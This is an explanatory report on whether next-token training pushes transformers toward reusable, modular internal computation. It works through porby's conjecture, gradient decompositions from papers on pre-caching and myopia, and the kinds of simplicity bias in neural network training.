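# Does next-token training push transformers toward reusable, modular internal computation?

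## The argument and what it would mean for it to be true

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Almost all current models use the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Developers choose the design and the training text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Because nobody writes the model's inner workings by hand, researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the trained weights compute.

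One open question is whether training produces parts that a person could recognise. If a model carries out an operation with the same machinery wherever it is needed, a researcher needs to understand that machinery only once. If each ability had its own machinery, a developer could remove a dangerous ability and leave the rest intact. People call both situations "modular", although they are different and sometimes incompatible.

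There is a short argument that next-token training by itself pushes transformers towards general, reusable parts. Following it requires a rough idea of what a transformer computes.

### What a transformer computes

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the example "Dr Okafor examined the knee. Then Dr", we treat each word as one token for simplicity. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in large models. This vector is called the residual stream. At the start it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each of the model's layers in turn then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in.

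Attention, one of a layer's two components, moves information between positions. Each attention head (a layer has many) computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. Later positions get a weight of zero, so information travels only forwards through the text. The second "Dr" can draw on "Okafor", but not the reverse.

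The feedforward component works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result.

*information flow in transformers*, an essay on how these models arrange their computation, describes a further restriction by comparing the network to a program in which each block of code can reach only part of the program's state. Storing a value therefore does not make it available to everything that runs later. A head in layer 10 can read what layers 1 to 9 wrote at earlier positions, but nothing from the layers above. Whatever the last layer computes at one position affects the prediction there but never reaches any other position.

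The model uses the same weights at every position, so the head that processes the eighth token also processes the eight-hundredth, with different inputs.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the residual stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth costs about 4.6. Training minimises the sum over all positions of a text:

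L = −log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower this total, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The text stays fixed throughout, so even if the model puts a high probability on the wrong word at position 3, the right word is still at position 4.

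### What researchers look for inside

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of the text. If one direction represents "this text is in French", the residual stream vector has a large component along it in French passages and almost none in English ones.

A circuit is a set of heads or neurons, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. A well-known circuit can complete the name in the Dr Okafor example. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it, so the residual stream at "Okafor" also records that the preceding token was "Dr". In a later layer, at the second "Dr", an "induction head" computes a query that matches any position with that record, finds "Okafor", and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The circuit needs no information about doctors,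 and it completes repeated sequences of any kind.

Researchers commonly test such claims in two ways. In an ablation, they switch off a part of the network, or replace its output with an average, and measure which behaviours suffer. With a linear probe, they train a linear model to predict a property, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural, from the network's internal activations. A probe can succeed on information the network never uses, so a successful probe is weaker evidence than an ablation that impairs a behaviour.

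Both methods are complicated by superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these directions to store overlapping features, though this causes some interference. One neuron may then take part in several unrelated features, and ablating it will damage all of them.

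### The argument in six steps

The writer porby made the argument in a short comment, online by May 2024, on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic. The numbered steps below set out the argument.

1. The losses at later positions shape what the model computes at earlier positions.
2. The earlier computation has no access to the later tokens.
3. It must therefore be useful across many possible continuations. The less certain the continuation, the less the computation can specialise in serving any one of them.
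4. Neural network training tends to find simple solutions before, or instead of, complex ones. This simplicity bias penalises machinery that is rarely useful.
5. So the computation factors into parts with the widest possible use, or in porby's words "maximally reusable modules".
6. So many forms of search that spread their work in parallel over the tokens cannot develop, because they would need early positions to specialise on the strength of foresight that those positions lack.

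porby introduces the comment as another item for a "todo list" and offers neither a proof nor an experiment. It is a conjecture, and its verbs are those of a conjecture: the pressure "should" regularise the model, meaning that it should hold the model to simpler solutions. The order above also differs a little from the original. porby derives the reusable modules from the first three steps and brings in simplicity bias afterwards, as something that makes the sharing stronger. With simplicity bias as a premise of its own, it is easier to check how much of the conclusion depends on it.

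In the step about later losses, the influence runs through the internal vectors that later positions read. Later losses do not train the model to distort its prediction at position 3 to make position 4 easier. Because the training text is fixed, a distorted prediction raises the loss at position 3 and does not lower any later loss. For example, the previous-token head's record that "the token before this one was Dr" helps little with the prediction right after "Okafor". It is mainly useful to the induction head several words later.

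A simplified calculation illustrates the steps on uncertainty and simplicity. If a part of the network lowers the later loss by b in a continuation that has probability p, its average benefit is p × b, summed over all continuations in which it helps. A specialised part that lowers the loss by 1.0 in 2% of continuations has an average benefit of 0.02, while a general part that lowers it by only 0.1 in half of them has an average benefit of 0.05. If the context makes the special case 90% likely, the specialised part's average benefit rises to 0.9, far more than the general part's. This is what porby means when he ties specialisation to confidence about the future. Simplicity bias would then act like a fixed penalty on each part, which may be larger than the specialised part's original benefit of 0.02.

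The comment's argument relies on an unstated premise that a rarely useful part has only a modest benefit when it is used. If the specialised part saved 5.0 in its 2% of cases, it would be worth 0.10 by the same arithmetic, twice as much as the general one.

porby also suggests a picture of the result: the internal representation as a "probability-weighted blend" of representations useful to possible futures. In a simple case this is exactly right. If continuation A would be served best by the vector a, continuation B by the vector b, and the loss grows with the squared distance from the ideal vector, then the best compromise is p·a + (1 − p)·b, with p the probability of A. But a blend of two specialised vectors is not yet a reusable part. It is a compromise that suits neither case. And with room to spare the model need not compromise at all, since it can write the preparation for A in one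 set of directions and the preparation for B in another, and leave it to the later position to read whichever it needs. Uncertainty about the future forces generality only where space or computation is scarce. The move from "useful across many futures" to "built from reusable parts" is the least secure in the argument, and it depends heavily on what simplicity bias really does.

### Reuse, separation and factored representation

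The phrase "reusable modules" covers at least three properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Reuse means that the same part does the same job for many tasks, contexts or positions. A house reuses its electricity supply, since the oven, the lamps and the router all depend on it. A transformer reuses a previous-token head if that head helps complete repeated surnames, variable names in code and quoted phrases.

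Separation means that a part serves one function, and that removing it harms that function and little else. An example in a transformer would be a group of neurons whose ablation ruins the model's French but leaves its English, arithmetic and code unchanged.

In a factored representation, the model stores independent aspects of the data in separate subspaces at right angles to each other, instead of in one joint code. Similarly, a restaurant with three starters, four mains and two desserts can let guests make three choices from nine dishes, or it can print a list of 24 numbered set menus. Both systems cover every meal, but a guest who wants a different dessert can change just that choice in the first system, while in the second they need a new menu number that has no systematic relation to the old one. For a transformer, the aspects might be the language of a text and whether the subject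 of the sentence is singular or plural. If the model stores them in factored form, a researcher can shift the vector from "singular" to "plural" without changing the language.

The closer a model came to being "maximally reusable", the worse it would do on a test for separable abilities. An attention head that serves a hundred tasks cannot specialize in any one of them, and ablating it will damage all hundred. But the head may still perform a single, well-defined operation, such as copying the previous token, and in that sense be a good module. Whether the effect of an ablation looks narrow or broad then depends on whether the researcher counts operations or tasks.

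A part can also be separate without being reused. Suppose a few neurons store the wording of one software licence. Removing them would harm only the model's ability to recite that licence, so they would pass a test for separation. But they would rarely be useful, and the argument implies that training should discourage such parts.

Factored representation is independent of both reuse and modularity. The same neurons might write the text's language and the subject's grammatical number into separate subspaces of the residual stream. The two features would then be represented separately, even though the computation that produces them isn't modular.

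The same finding can therefore support modularity in one sense and count against it in another. Neurons that serve only French, for example, are evidence of separation but also evidence against the claim that computation factors into parts with the widest possible use. Read strictly, porby's conclusion is about reuse, and that is the reading to test first.

### What would count for and against each step

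Calculus can settle whether losses at later positions send a training signal to earlier ones, but it takes experiments to measure how much that signal changes the model. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’*, a summary of a paper on this question, describes two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even though it does not help the immediate prediction. With breadcrumbs, the information that best serves the immediate prediction happens to help later ones too. An experimenter can separate the two by training one model normally and another with the signal from later losses cut off. If the second model predicts clearly worse and lacks features that the first computes ahead of time, later losses do shape earlier computation. If the two models perform about equally well, the signal exists but has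 little effect, and an argument that starts from it has little to explain.

In a standard transformer, earlier computation has no access to later tokens, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Changing the last word of a text leaves the activations at all earlier positions the same. A transformer whose attention runs in both directions would not satisfy the premise. Experiments can show how much the restriction matters, because a model may still predict later tokens that it can't access. Halfway through a well-known piece of legal boilerplate, for example, the next fifty tokens are nearly certain, so the premise still holds but no longer gives any reason for generality.

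The claim that uncertainty limits specialisation is best tested on artificial data in which the experimenter sets how predictable the continuation is. If the claim is true, the model's preparation should be narrow where the continuation is nearly certain and increasingly general as uncertainty grows. Evidence against the claim would be a model that computes a separate, detailed preparation for each of several likely continuations in parallel. Probes could reveal such preparations, but only an intervention could show that later positions use them.

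Later positions have more of the text available, so it often takes less computation to work something out there than to prepare for it many tokens earlier without that text. A model might therefore leave highly specific work undone at early positions because postponing it has no downside. The result would look like the generality that porby predicts, which makes the test harder to interpret. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter has to restrict the computation available at later positions, for instance by limiting the number of layers, so that they cannot make up for work left undone earlier.

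Testing the simplicity bias step means comparing frequently needed mechanisms with rarely needed ones that help just as much when they are used. The step gains support if models learn shared mechanisms first and rarely needed ones late or never. It loses support if large models eventually build special-purpose mechanisms for rare cases, or keep several copies of a mechanism where one would do. Model size probably matters, because a bias against extra mechanisms has the most effect when the model has little room for them.

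The conclusion about reusable parts needs the most careful test, because a transformer reuses its weights across positions by design. If the same head copies the previous token at position 8 and at position 800, that is not evidence about the effects of training. Evidence has to come from reuse across tasks or contexts, such as finding that the same heads perform the same operation in different tasks and that ablating them damages all of these tasks. Finding separate machinery for essentially the same operation would count against the conclusion.

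Even if reuse across tasks is widespread, shared structure in the data or simplicity bias alone could produce it, with no contribution from later losses. A comparison with a model trained without the signal from later positions would again settle the question. If that model reuses its parts just as much, porby's conclusion is true but his explanation is wrong.

porby has sketched, for a related purpose, an experiment that would bear on reuse across tasks. It compares four models:

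- one learns ten artificial "languages" with no structure in common;
- one learns languages that differ on the surface and share an underlying structure, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "three plus four equals seven";
- one learns the same related languages and also practises translating between them;
- one gets the same translation practice except for a single pair of languages, so that success on that pair could come only from a general solution.

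The experimenter then removes some of the material from training, continues with the rest, and measures how fast the corresponding ability decays. If the abilities share machinery, training on the remaining material should help preserve it, so the decay should be slower. Fast decay is harder to interpret, because the model might keep the shared machinery and lose only the connection that activates it. Only examining the circuits could show whether this had happened.

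The last claim is about search in parallel over tokens. To do this, a model would have to assign different parts of the work to different positions, such as one candidate chess move to each, and combine the results at a later position. Finding a circuit that does this in an ordinarily trained model would be evidence against the claim. Persistent failure on tasks that require such a search would be evidence for it, but only if the failure has the cause that porby names.

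Existing results show how much that condition matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple planning task in which the model receives a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from one centre, and has to give the path from the centre to the end of a particular arm. A transformer and Mamba, which does not use attention, both failed the task when trained by teacher forcing, the usual method, in which the model always receives the correct preceding tokens and predicts the next one. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to this method, and they report preliminary evidence that training models to predict several tokens in advance resolves it. Because Mamba failed in the same way, it is hard to blame attention, and the apparent success of predicting several tokens suggests a poor training signal more than a general inability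 to plan ahead.

*Thinking into the Future*, a 2026 paper, offers similar evidence. Its training method feeds the model's internal vectors back into the context for several steps before the model outputs a token, and trains the resulting predictions against the tokens that actually follow. Models trained this way did substantially better than ordinary next-token models on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA, another planning task, so ordinary training does leave useful lookahead undeveloped on such tasks. But the method adds both computation before each token and direct training on later tokens, and the gain may come from either. Neither explanation would show that pressure towards reusable parts had kept the ordinary models from searching.

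## How the loss on later tokens trains earlier positions

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it is hard to tell which position a change in the weights helps. To work this out, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat each position as having its own copy of the weights, compute the gradient for each copy, and then set all the copies equal again.

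### One copy of the weights per position

Write θ₁ for the copy at position 1, θ₂ for the copy at position 2, and so on. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, where the model predicts token j + 1. Information travels only forwards, so ℓⱼ depends on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ and on no later ones. When all copies equal the same θ, a small change in θ moves every copy at once, and the chain rule adds up the effects on the total loss L:

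∂L/∂θ = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all pairs (i, j) with j ≥ i

Each term pairs the computation at position i with the loss at position j. In a square table with rows i and columns j, every entry below the diagonal is zero, because weights at a later position cannot affect an earlier loss. The diagonal entries, where i = j, train each position on its own prediction. The entries above the diagonal, where j > i, train position i on the losses at later positions, and Wu and colleagues identify them as the signal that encourages pre-caching.

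If we count the full stop as a token, "Dr Okafor examined the knee. Then Dr" has eight positions. Pairing each position's computation with the loss at the same or a later position gives 36 pairs, and in 28 of them the loss is at a later position. The pair (2, 8) connects the computation at "Okafor" with the loss at the second "Dr". This pair's gradient strengthens the previous-token head, which records at position 2 that the preceding token was "Dr". The induction head uses that record at position 8.

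A model with a single weight shows the calculation in full. At position 1 it multiplies its input x₁ by θ₁, and the result serves both as its prediction and as the state that position 2 reads. At position 2 it predicts θ₂x₂ plus that state. Let the inputs be 1 and 2, the correct answers 1 and 5, the loss half the squared error, and the weight 1 at both positions. The predictions are then 1 and 3, and the gradient has three terms:

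- the pair (1, 1) contributes 0, because the prediction at position 1 is already correct;
- the pair (2, 2) contributes −4, the error of −2 times the input of 2;
- the pair (1, 2) contributes −2, the same error times the input of 1.

The total gradient is −6, so gradient descent raises the weight, which makes the prediction at position 1 worse. Training ends at a weight of 1.6, where position 1 predicts 1.6 instead of the correct answer, 1, and the total loss is 0.20.

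However, the fit at position 1 is worse because both positions share a weight. If each position had its own separately trained copy, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2 would fit both answers perfectly. The gradient term for the pair (1, 2) would still start at −2, but it would shrink to zero as training θ₂ removed the error at position 2. An off-diagonal gradient during training therefore doesn't prove that the finished model prepares anything for later positions.

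In a real transformer, the later loss reaches earlier positions through attention. If a head at position j gives position i a weight of 0.3, the value vector at i receives 0.3 times the gradient at the head's output. If the weight is zero, no gradient flows back to i from that head. Gradient also flows through the keys, which help determine the weights. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of individual tokens in the later stages of training, treats the route through the value vectors as dominant. It writes this route's contribution as a product of three derivatives: the later loss with respect to the residual stream at the later position, that stream with respect to the residual stream at the earlier position one layer below, and the earlier stream with respect to the model's parameters.

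The influence can also travel in several hops. It has four routes between positions 1 and 4: directly, through position 2, through position 3, or through both. Wu and colleagues' full formula sums over all such routes. Each hop moves up one layer, so a two-layer model allows at most two hops. No other position uses the output of the last layer's feedforward component, so that component receives only the diagonal part of the gradient.

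### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and two measures of myopia

Storing at "Okafor" the information that "Dr" came before it is close to a pure case of pre-caching, because the information is needed at a later position but hardly needed to predict the token right after "Okafor". In "The dogs are barking because they are hungry", marking the subject as plural at "dogs" is an example of breadcrumbs, because it helps predict "are" immediately and "they" a few words later.

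In both cases, a later position in the finished model uses information from an earlier one. They differ in what the model would have learned without the off-diagonal terms. Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if each position minimises only its own loss. If each position has its own copy of the weights, this means choosing θ₁ to minimise ℓ₁, then holding θ₁ fixed and choosing θ₂ to minimise ℓ₂, and so on to the end of the text.

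Shared weights complicate this. Minimising ℓⱼ over a shared θ also changes what the model computes at positions 1 to j − 1, so even training on a single position's loss would reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues therefore call a set of weights θ̃ myopic if it satisfies a condition that holds the past fixed:

θ̃ minimises Σ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ

The weights θ̃ are myopic if, when all earlier positions use θ̃, no other choice of weights at the current position lowers the summed loss. To find such weights, they run gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms. They prove that this procedure converges to a myopic solution if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with one lowest point, and if the model depends more on its present weights than on its past ones. The loss of a real transformer is not convex, so the theorem gives a reason to use the procedure but does not guarantee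 that it reaches a myopic solution.

The myopia gap is the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. In the one-weight model, myopic training drops the term for the pair (1, 2) and ends at a weight of about 1.571 instead of 1.6. The total loss there is 0.204, so the gap is 0.004.

A small gap is ambiguous because it is the difference between two opposing effects. Ignoring the future frees capacity for the current prediction, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia bonus, but it also leaves later positions without prepared information, which they call the myopia malus. A gap of 0.02 could come from a bonus of 0.50 and a malus of 0.52, or from a bonus of 0.01 and a malus of 0.03. In the first case the ordinary model gives up a lot of current accuracy to prepare for later positions, and in the second it gives up almost none.

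Measuring the bonus exactly would take a separate training run for every position. The local myopia bonus is a cheaper substitute. It starts from an ordinarily trained model with weights θ* and measures how far the summed loss could fall if the past still ran on θ* and the current position used whatever weights suited it best:

local myopia bonus = max over θ of Σ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

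In practice, the experimenter freezes the trained model and trains a second model that reads the frozen model's states at all past positions. Because no later position reads the second model's own states, it can use its whole capacity to predict the next token. If it predicted much better than the original, that would mean the original model gives up some accuracy on the current token to prepare for later positions. In the one-weight model, the local bonus is also 0.004. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with a small GPT-2 model, both measures were small.

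All these quantities depend on both the model's design and its training data. A deep model may have enough layers to compute something at the position where it is needed, while a shallow one trained on the same text has to start at an earlier position.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that predicting the next token competes with carrying information forward for later tokens. They call the diagonal terms of the gradient the prediction part and the off-diagonal terms the state part, and point out that both pass through the same residual stream vectors. Their modified transformer inserts an extra token after every input token. The input positions carry information forward, while the extra positions make the predictions and can no longer be attended to after 64 tokens. At 1.68 billion parameters, this design reduced the validation loss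 from 2.458 to 2.390.

The extra token also gives the model an additional step of computation, so Monea and colleagues trained a control that has this step but makes the extra position do both jobs. It reached 2.410, so about 70% of the improvement at this size came without separating the jobs. The remaining advantage of about 0.02 appeared at all five model sizes, from 53 million parameters upwards, and a repeat with three random seeds at the second-smallest size confirmed that the separated design beat the control. This is good evidence that the two jobs compete, though the effect is modest.

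For each distance k, they also divided the size of the gradient from the loss k tokens ahead by the size of the gradient from the position's own loss. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the input positions received relatively more gradient from later losses at every distance, and the extra positions received less. This confirms that the design routes the signals as intended. The ratio doesn't measure whether the two losses conflict, though, because two gradients of equal size can point in the same direction, so that the same change improves both predictions.

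### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradient

The sum over pairs covers all the weights at once and does not explain where any particular feature came from. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) start from the feature instead. They choose one layer k and one position i, and sort the gradient by its relation to r, the residual stream vector there.

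Their tool is the stop-gradient, an operation that leaves r unchanged while the model computes its predictions but treats r as a constant when the training procedure computes derivatives. Write ℓⱼˢ for the loss at position j with this stop in place. Its value equals ℓⱼ, but its gradient lacks every path that runs through r. The difference between the two gradients therefore isolates the paths that do run through r. This gives three components:

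- **Direct:** ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ − ∂ℓᵢˢ/∂θ. The loss on the immediate next token trains the weights through r.
- **Pre-cached:** Σ (∂ℓⱼ/∂θ − ∂ℓⱼˢ/∂θ) over all j ≠ i. Losses at later positions train the weights through r. Earlier positions contribute zero, since nothing flows from r to them.
- **Shared:** Σ ∂ℓⱼˢ/∂θ over all j. This is the gradient that reaches the weights without passing through r.

The split covers the whole gradient because every path either passes through r or avoids it, and a path through r ends at the loss for position i or for a later position. We can also check this by adding the three lines. Every term with a stop appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the ordinary gradient ∂L/∂θ.

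We can apply the split to the one-weight model, whose total gradient was −6 at the start. The result depends on which position supplies r:

| Vector chosen as r | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at position 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Prediction at position 2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The contribution of −2 from the pair (1, 2) counts as pre-cached for position 1 and as direct for position 2. Both labels are correct because the contribution comes from the loss at position 2, which is later than position 1. It improves the prediction at position 2, partly by changing the information that position 2 receives from position 1.

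Rofin and colleagues call the effect of the shared component "circuit sharing." Because all positions use the same weights, a computation learned for one position also appears at others. Suppose a feature is useless for predicting the next token at position i but useful at position j. The loss at j trains the weights to compute it, and the same weights also compute it at i if the inputs at the two positions are similar enough.

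Some computation that looks like planning may come from the loss on the next token instead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) cites the finding that language models retrieve facts about a noun as soon as it appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". janus takes this as computation for the future, and it may be. But web pages also contain phrases like "Eiffel Tower Paris tickets", in which the location is the next token. The loss on such phrases could train the model to retrieve the location after every mention of the tower, whether or not a later position needs it.

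Circuit sharing therefore gives a transformer reuse across positions before any simplicity bias acts. The model would have to learn an additional condition based on position to confine a head's work to one position. A myopic model also has this kind of reuse, because its diagonal terms all train the same weights. porby's argument depends on later losses also producing reuse across tasks and contexts.

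The shared component includes the gradient for layers above r, which cannot affect a feature at r. It also includes signals from later losses that train other positions to prepare information. If attention in a lower layer reads position i before r is complete, a later loss can train position i's own lower layers by a path that avoids r, and that gradient counts as shared. Later losses may therefore have played a part even when the shared component is large. The three-way split and the division into diagonal and off-diagonal pairs measure different things, and their terms do not match one to one.

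An experimenter can remove circuit sharing by training one set of weights for positions before a point m and another for positions after it. The later positions still attend to the earlier ones, and gradients from the later losses still flow back to them. This intervention is independent of myopic training, so Rofin and colleagues can apply either one alone or both together.

The two interventions remove different ways of learning a feature. If a feature doesn't help predict the next token at any position, no position's own loss trains the model to compute it, so shared weights can't carry it from one position to another. Only later losses can train it. This matters for circuits with several steps, such as one where a first attention layer collects information that is useless until a second layer combines it. Later losses can still train such a circuit when the weights are separate, although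 each set of weights has to learn its own version.

The two papers also describe myopic training differently. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient at the residual stream of past positions, so the weights that turn this stream into keys and values still learn how to make past information readable. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the keys and values, which would be more restrictive because the key and value weights would learn only from each position's attention to itself. Gaps measured with the two cuts may therefore not be comparable.

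To trace a feature through training, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and fit a linear probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the run with the same random seed and data order. At every training step, they measure the mismatch between the current model and the finished one as half the squared difference in the feature's strength. They calculate how much a small step along each gradient component would change this mismatch, call that change the component's influence, and add it up over the run. Adam, a common optimiser, uses running averages of past gradients, so they keep a separate average for each component and make the three parts add up to the actual step.

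The sums show which signals pushed the feature towards its final form over the actual course of training. Finding out what would have happened without one of those signals requires training a model with that signal removed, since another might have had the same effect in its place.

### Informing later predictions without steering the text

The training text is fixed, so the derivative of each input token with respect to the weights is zero. The loss on later tokens therefore does not train predictions at earlier positions to favour tokens that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

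Suppose the next word is "yes" in half of the training texts and "no" in the other half. The loss on the remaining text is 1 after "yes" and 3 after "no". A calibrated model gives each word a probability of 50%, so its loss at this position is 0.69. If it raised "yes" to 90%, its average loss there would rise to 1.20, and the average later loss would stay at 2 because half of the texts would still continue with "no". If training instead scored text sampled from the model, the same change would reduce the average later loss to 1.2. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for favoring words that make later text easier to predict, which is why janus calls it "consequence-blind".

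Caspar Oesterheld modeled the distinction with three functions in a comment on the essay. The function f interprets an input x, g₁ predicts the first token from f's output, and g₂ predicts the second token from f's output and the true first token. Both losses train f. If f is too small to support both predictions fully, training may give up some accuracy on the first token to gain more on the second, and if the first token is easy to predict, most of f's capacity can go to the second.

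Only the first loss trains g₁. Suppose the first token is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second is the eleventh, 89. In principle, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, encoding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals so that g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training discourages this because the extra digits make the first prediction less accurate, and g₂ receives the true 55 whatever g₁ outputs. In a transformer, most of the network resembles f, and the last feedforward layer resembles g₁.

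The distinction also applies after pre-training. *AlphaToken* splits gradients into own-loss and future-loss parts in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, and in direct preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If those answers are fixed in advance, no gradient passes through a sampled token either.

In reinforcement learning on text that the model generates, by contrast, an early token becomes an input to everything that follows, and the reward at the end raises or lowers that token's probability. A commenter on janus's essay made this point about OpenAI's o1, which learned by reinforcement on its own chains of thought. janus also warns that training on model-written text weakens the assumption, since the text is then no longer independent of how such models behave. Porby's argument is about next-token training,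 so it depends only on the internal route, which does exist.

### What usefulness across futures requires

An early position cannot see which continuation will follow, and training averages over the continuations that occur. Given the text so far, the expected gradient from a later loss is

Σ p(c) · ∂ℓⱼ(c)/∂θᵢ, summed over all continuations c

This is an exact probability-weighted blend of training signals. The resulting representation may also be a blend, or it may consist of reusable parts, depending on how much the state can hold and on what information about its situation is available at the later position.

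In an example constructed for this report, an early position has access to two independent quantities, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output at a later position is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The loss is the squared error.

Suppose first that the state has room for one number, which must be a weighted sum of A and B. (Without this restriction, a single number of unlimited precision could encode both.) The later position can use the intervening text to determine which quantity it needs. The average loss is lowest when the state stores only A. The later position then makes no error in the 90% of cases that need A and has an expected squared error of 1 in the 10% that need B, so the average loss is 0.10. Storing A and B with equal weight gives an average loss of 0.50, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.11.

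Storing only A remains best as long as the probability of A is above 50%, even if it is only 51%. At exactly 50%, all weighted sums perform equally well. In this case, greater uncertainty reduces the benefit of specialisation but doesn't make the stored information more general.

If the later position has no information about which future occurred, it has to give the same answer in both cases. The best answer is then 0.9A + 0.1B, the blend that porby describes. Its average loss is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for always answering A. But later positions in real text usually have a good deal of information about which future occurred, because they have access to the tokens in between.

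Now give the state room for two numbers. It can store A and B separately and reach a loss of zero. It can equally store A + B and A − B, because half the sum of the two numbers recovers A and half their difference recovers B. Any invertible mixture works just as well, including A + B and B. The states differ only when we remove the second number and replace it with its average of 0:

| Numbers stored | Loss before removal | Loss when A is needed, after removal | Loss when B is needed, after removal | A and B in perpendicular directions? |
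|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A + B and A − B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| A + B and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

Only the first state passes a test of whether its numbers are stored separately. The second is still factored, although neither of its numbers belongs to A or B alone. The third is neither separate nor factored. All three work perfectly for both futures, so the later loss gives no reason to prefer any of them. A state must contain the information to be useful across futures, but this alone does not require the information to be modular.

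A penalty on large weights would break part of the tie. If we add up the squares of the weights that write the state and those that read it, the total is 4 for the separate state and 6 for the state with A + B and B. The total is also 4 for the state with A + B and A − B, once we divide both numbers by √2. The penalty can therefore favour perpendicular directions over non-perpendicular ones, but it does not favour storing one quantity per number. Its effect also comes from the training procedure, not from the later tokens that are unavailable to the early position.

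The example also doesn't require the model to reuse components. The model could compute A with one group of neurons and B with a separate group, and the state would still be useful for predicting either continuation.

This result depends on A and B being independent. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.8, that each is needed half the time, and that the state still holds one number. Storing A alone gives an average loss of 0.18, while storing their sum gives 0.10. The sum is the more general state, and it does better because the two futures require overlapping information and the state lacks room for both quantities. Without that overlap, uncertainty about which quantity will be needed would not give the sum an advantage.

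## Why learning might favour shared machinery, and when it would not

Any preference for reusable parts has to come from something in training other than the loss on later tokens, because that loss does not by itself favour a modular state over a mixed one. porby's argument relies on simplicity bias for this preference, but researchers use that term for at least three different effects.

### Three meanings of simplicity bias

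One meaning concerns how many settings of the weights produce each function. Suppose a function needs only ten of a layer's hundred neurons. If the outgoing weights of the other ninety are zero, their incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. A function that needs all hundred neurons leaves much less freedom in choosing the weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Pérez and colleagues, who found that the probability of random weights producing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity.

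Untrained transformers are already biased towards simple output. *Neural Redshift* (2024) tested transformers with random weights by prompting them with one token and letting them generate 100 more. The output tended to be compressible, although random weights could have produced random sequences. Layer normalisation, residual connections and the usual activation function tended to make the sequences simpler, while attention tended to make them more complex. Trained transformers seem to keep some of this bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews work by Hahn and Rofin, which found that transformers struggle to learn functions whose output is sensitive to small changes in the input, because a slight change in the weights ruins the solution.

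However, this bias applies to functions, not to the machinery that computes them. A network with one shared previous-token head can compute exactly the same function as a network with a separate copy of the head for each task. The shared version leaves more weights free, so it may also correspond to more weight settings, but this extrapolates from the results on functions.

Simplicity can also mean small weights. Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so acts like a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If several circuits produce the same output, weight decay favours the one that needs the smallest weights, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves this for a simplified model. Suppose circuit A needs weights twice as large as circuit B's to produce the same output, and doubling either circuit's output means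 doubling its weights. The penalty is then lowest when B supplies 80% of the output and A supplies 20%.

Weight decay gives a direct reason for reuse. If two tasks use separate copies of the same circuit, each copy has to reach full strength, so the total weight penalty is twice that of one shared circuit.

Gradient descent can have a similar effect without weight decay. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022) studied classifiers in which each neuron switches between sets of weights depending on the input. They proved that if the loss approaches zero and the weights settle into a fixed direction, that direction satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the sum of squared weights. Training also favoured similar predictions in contexts that share some of their weights, which improved accuracy on handwritten digits. But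 the theorem does not cover language models directly, because the next word is often uncertain and so the loss on ordinary text can't approach zero.

Small weights aren't necessary for a general solution either. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned general solutions to modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, even as their weights kept growing. Weight decay may still help where developers use it.

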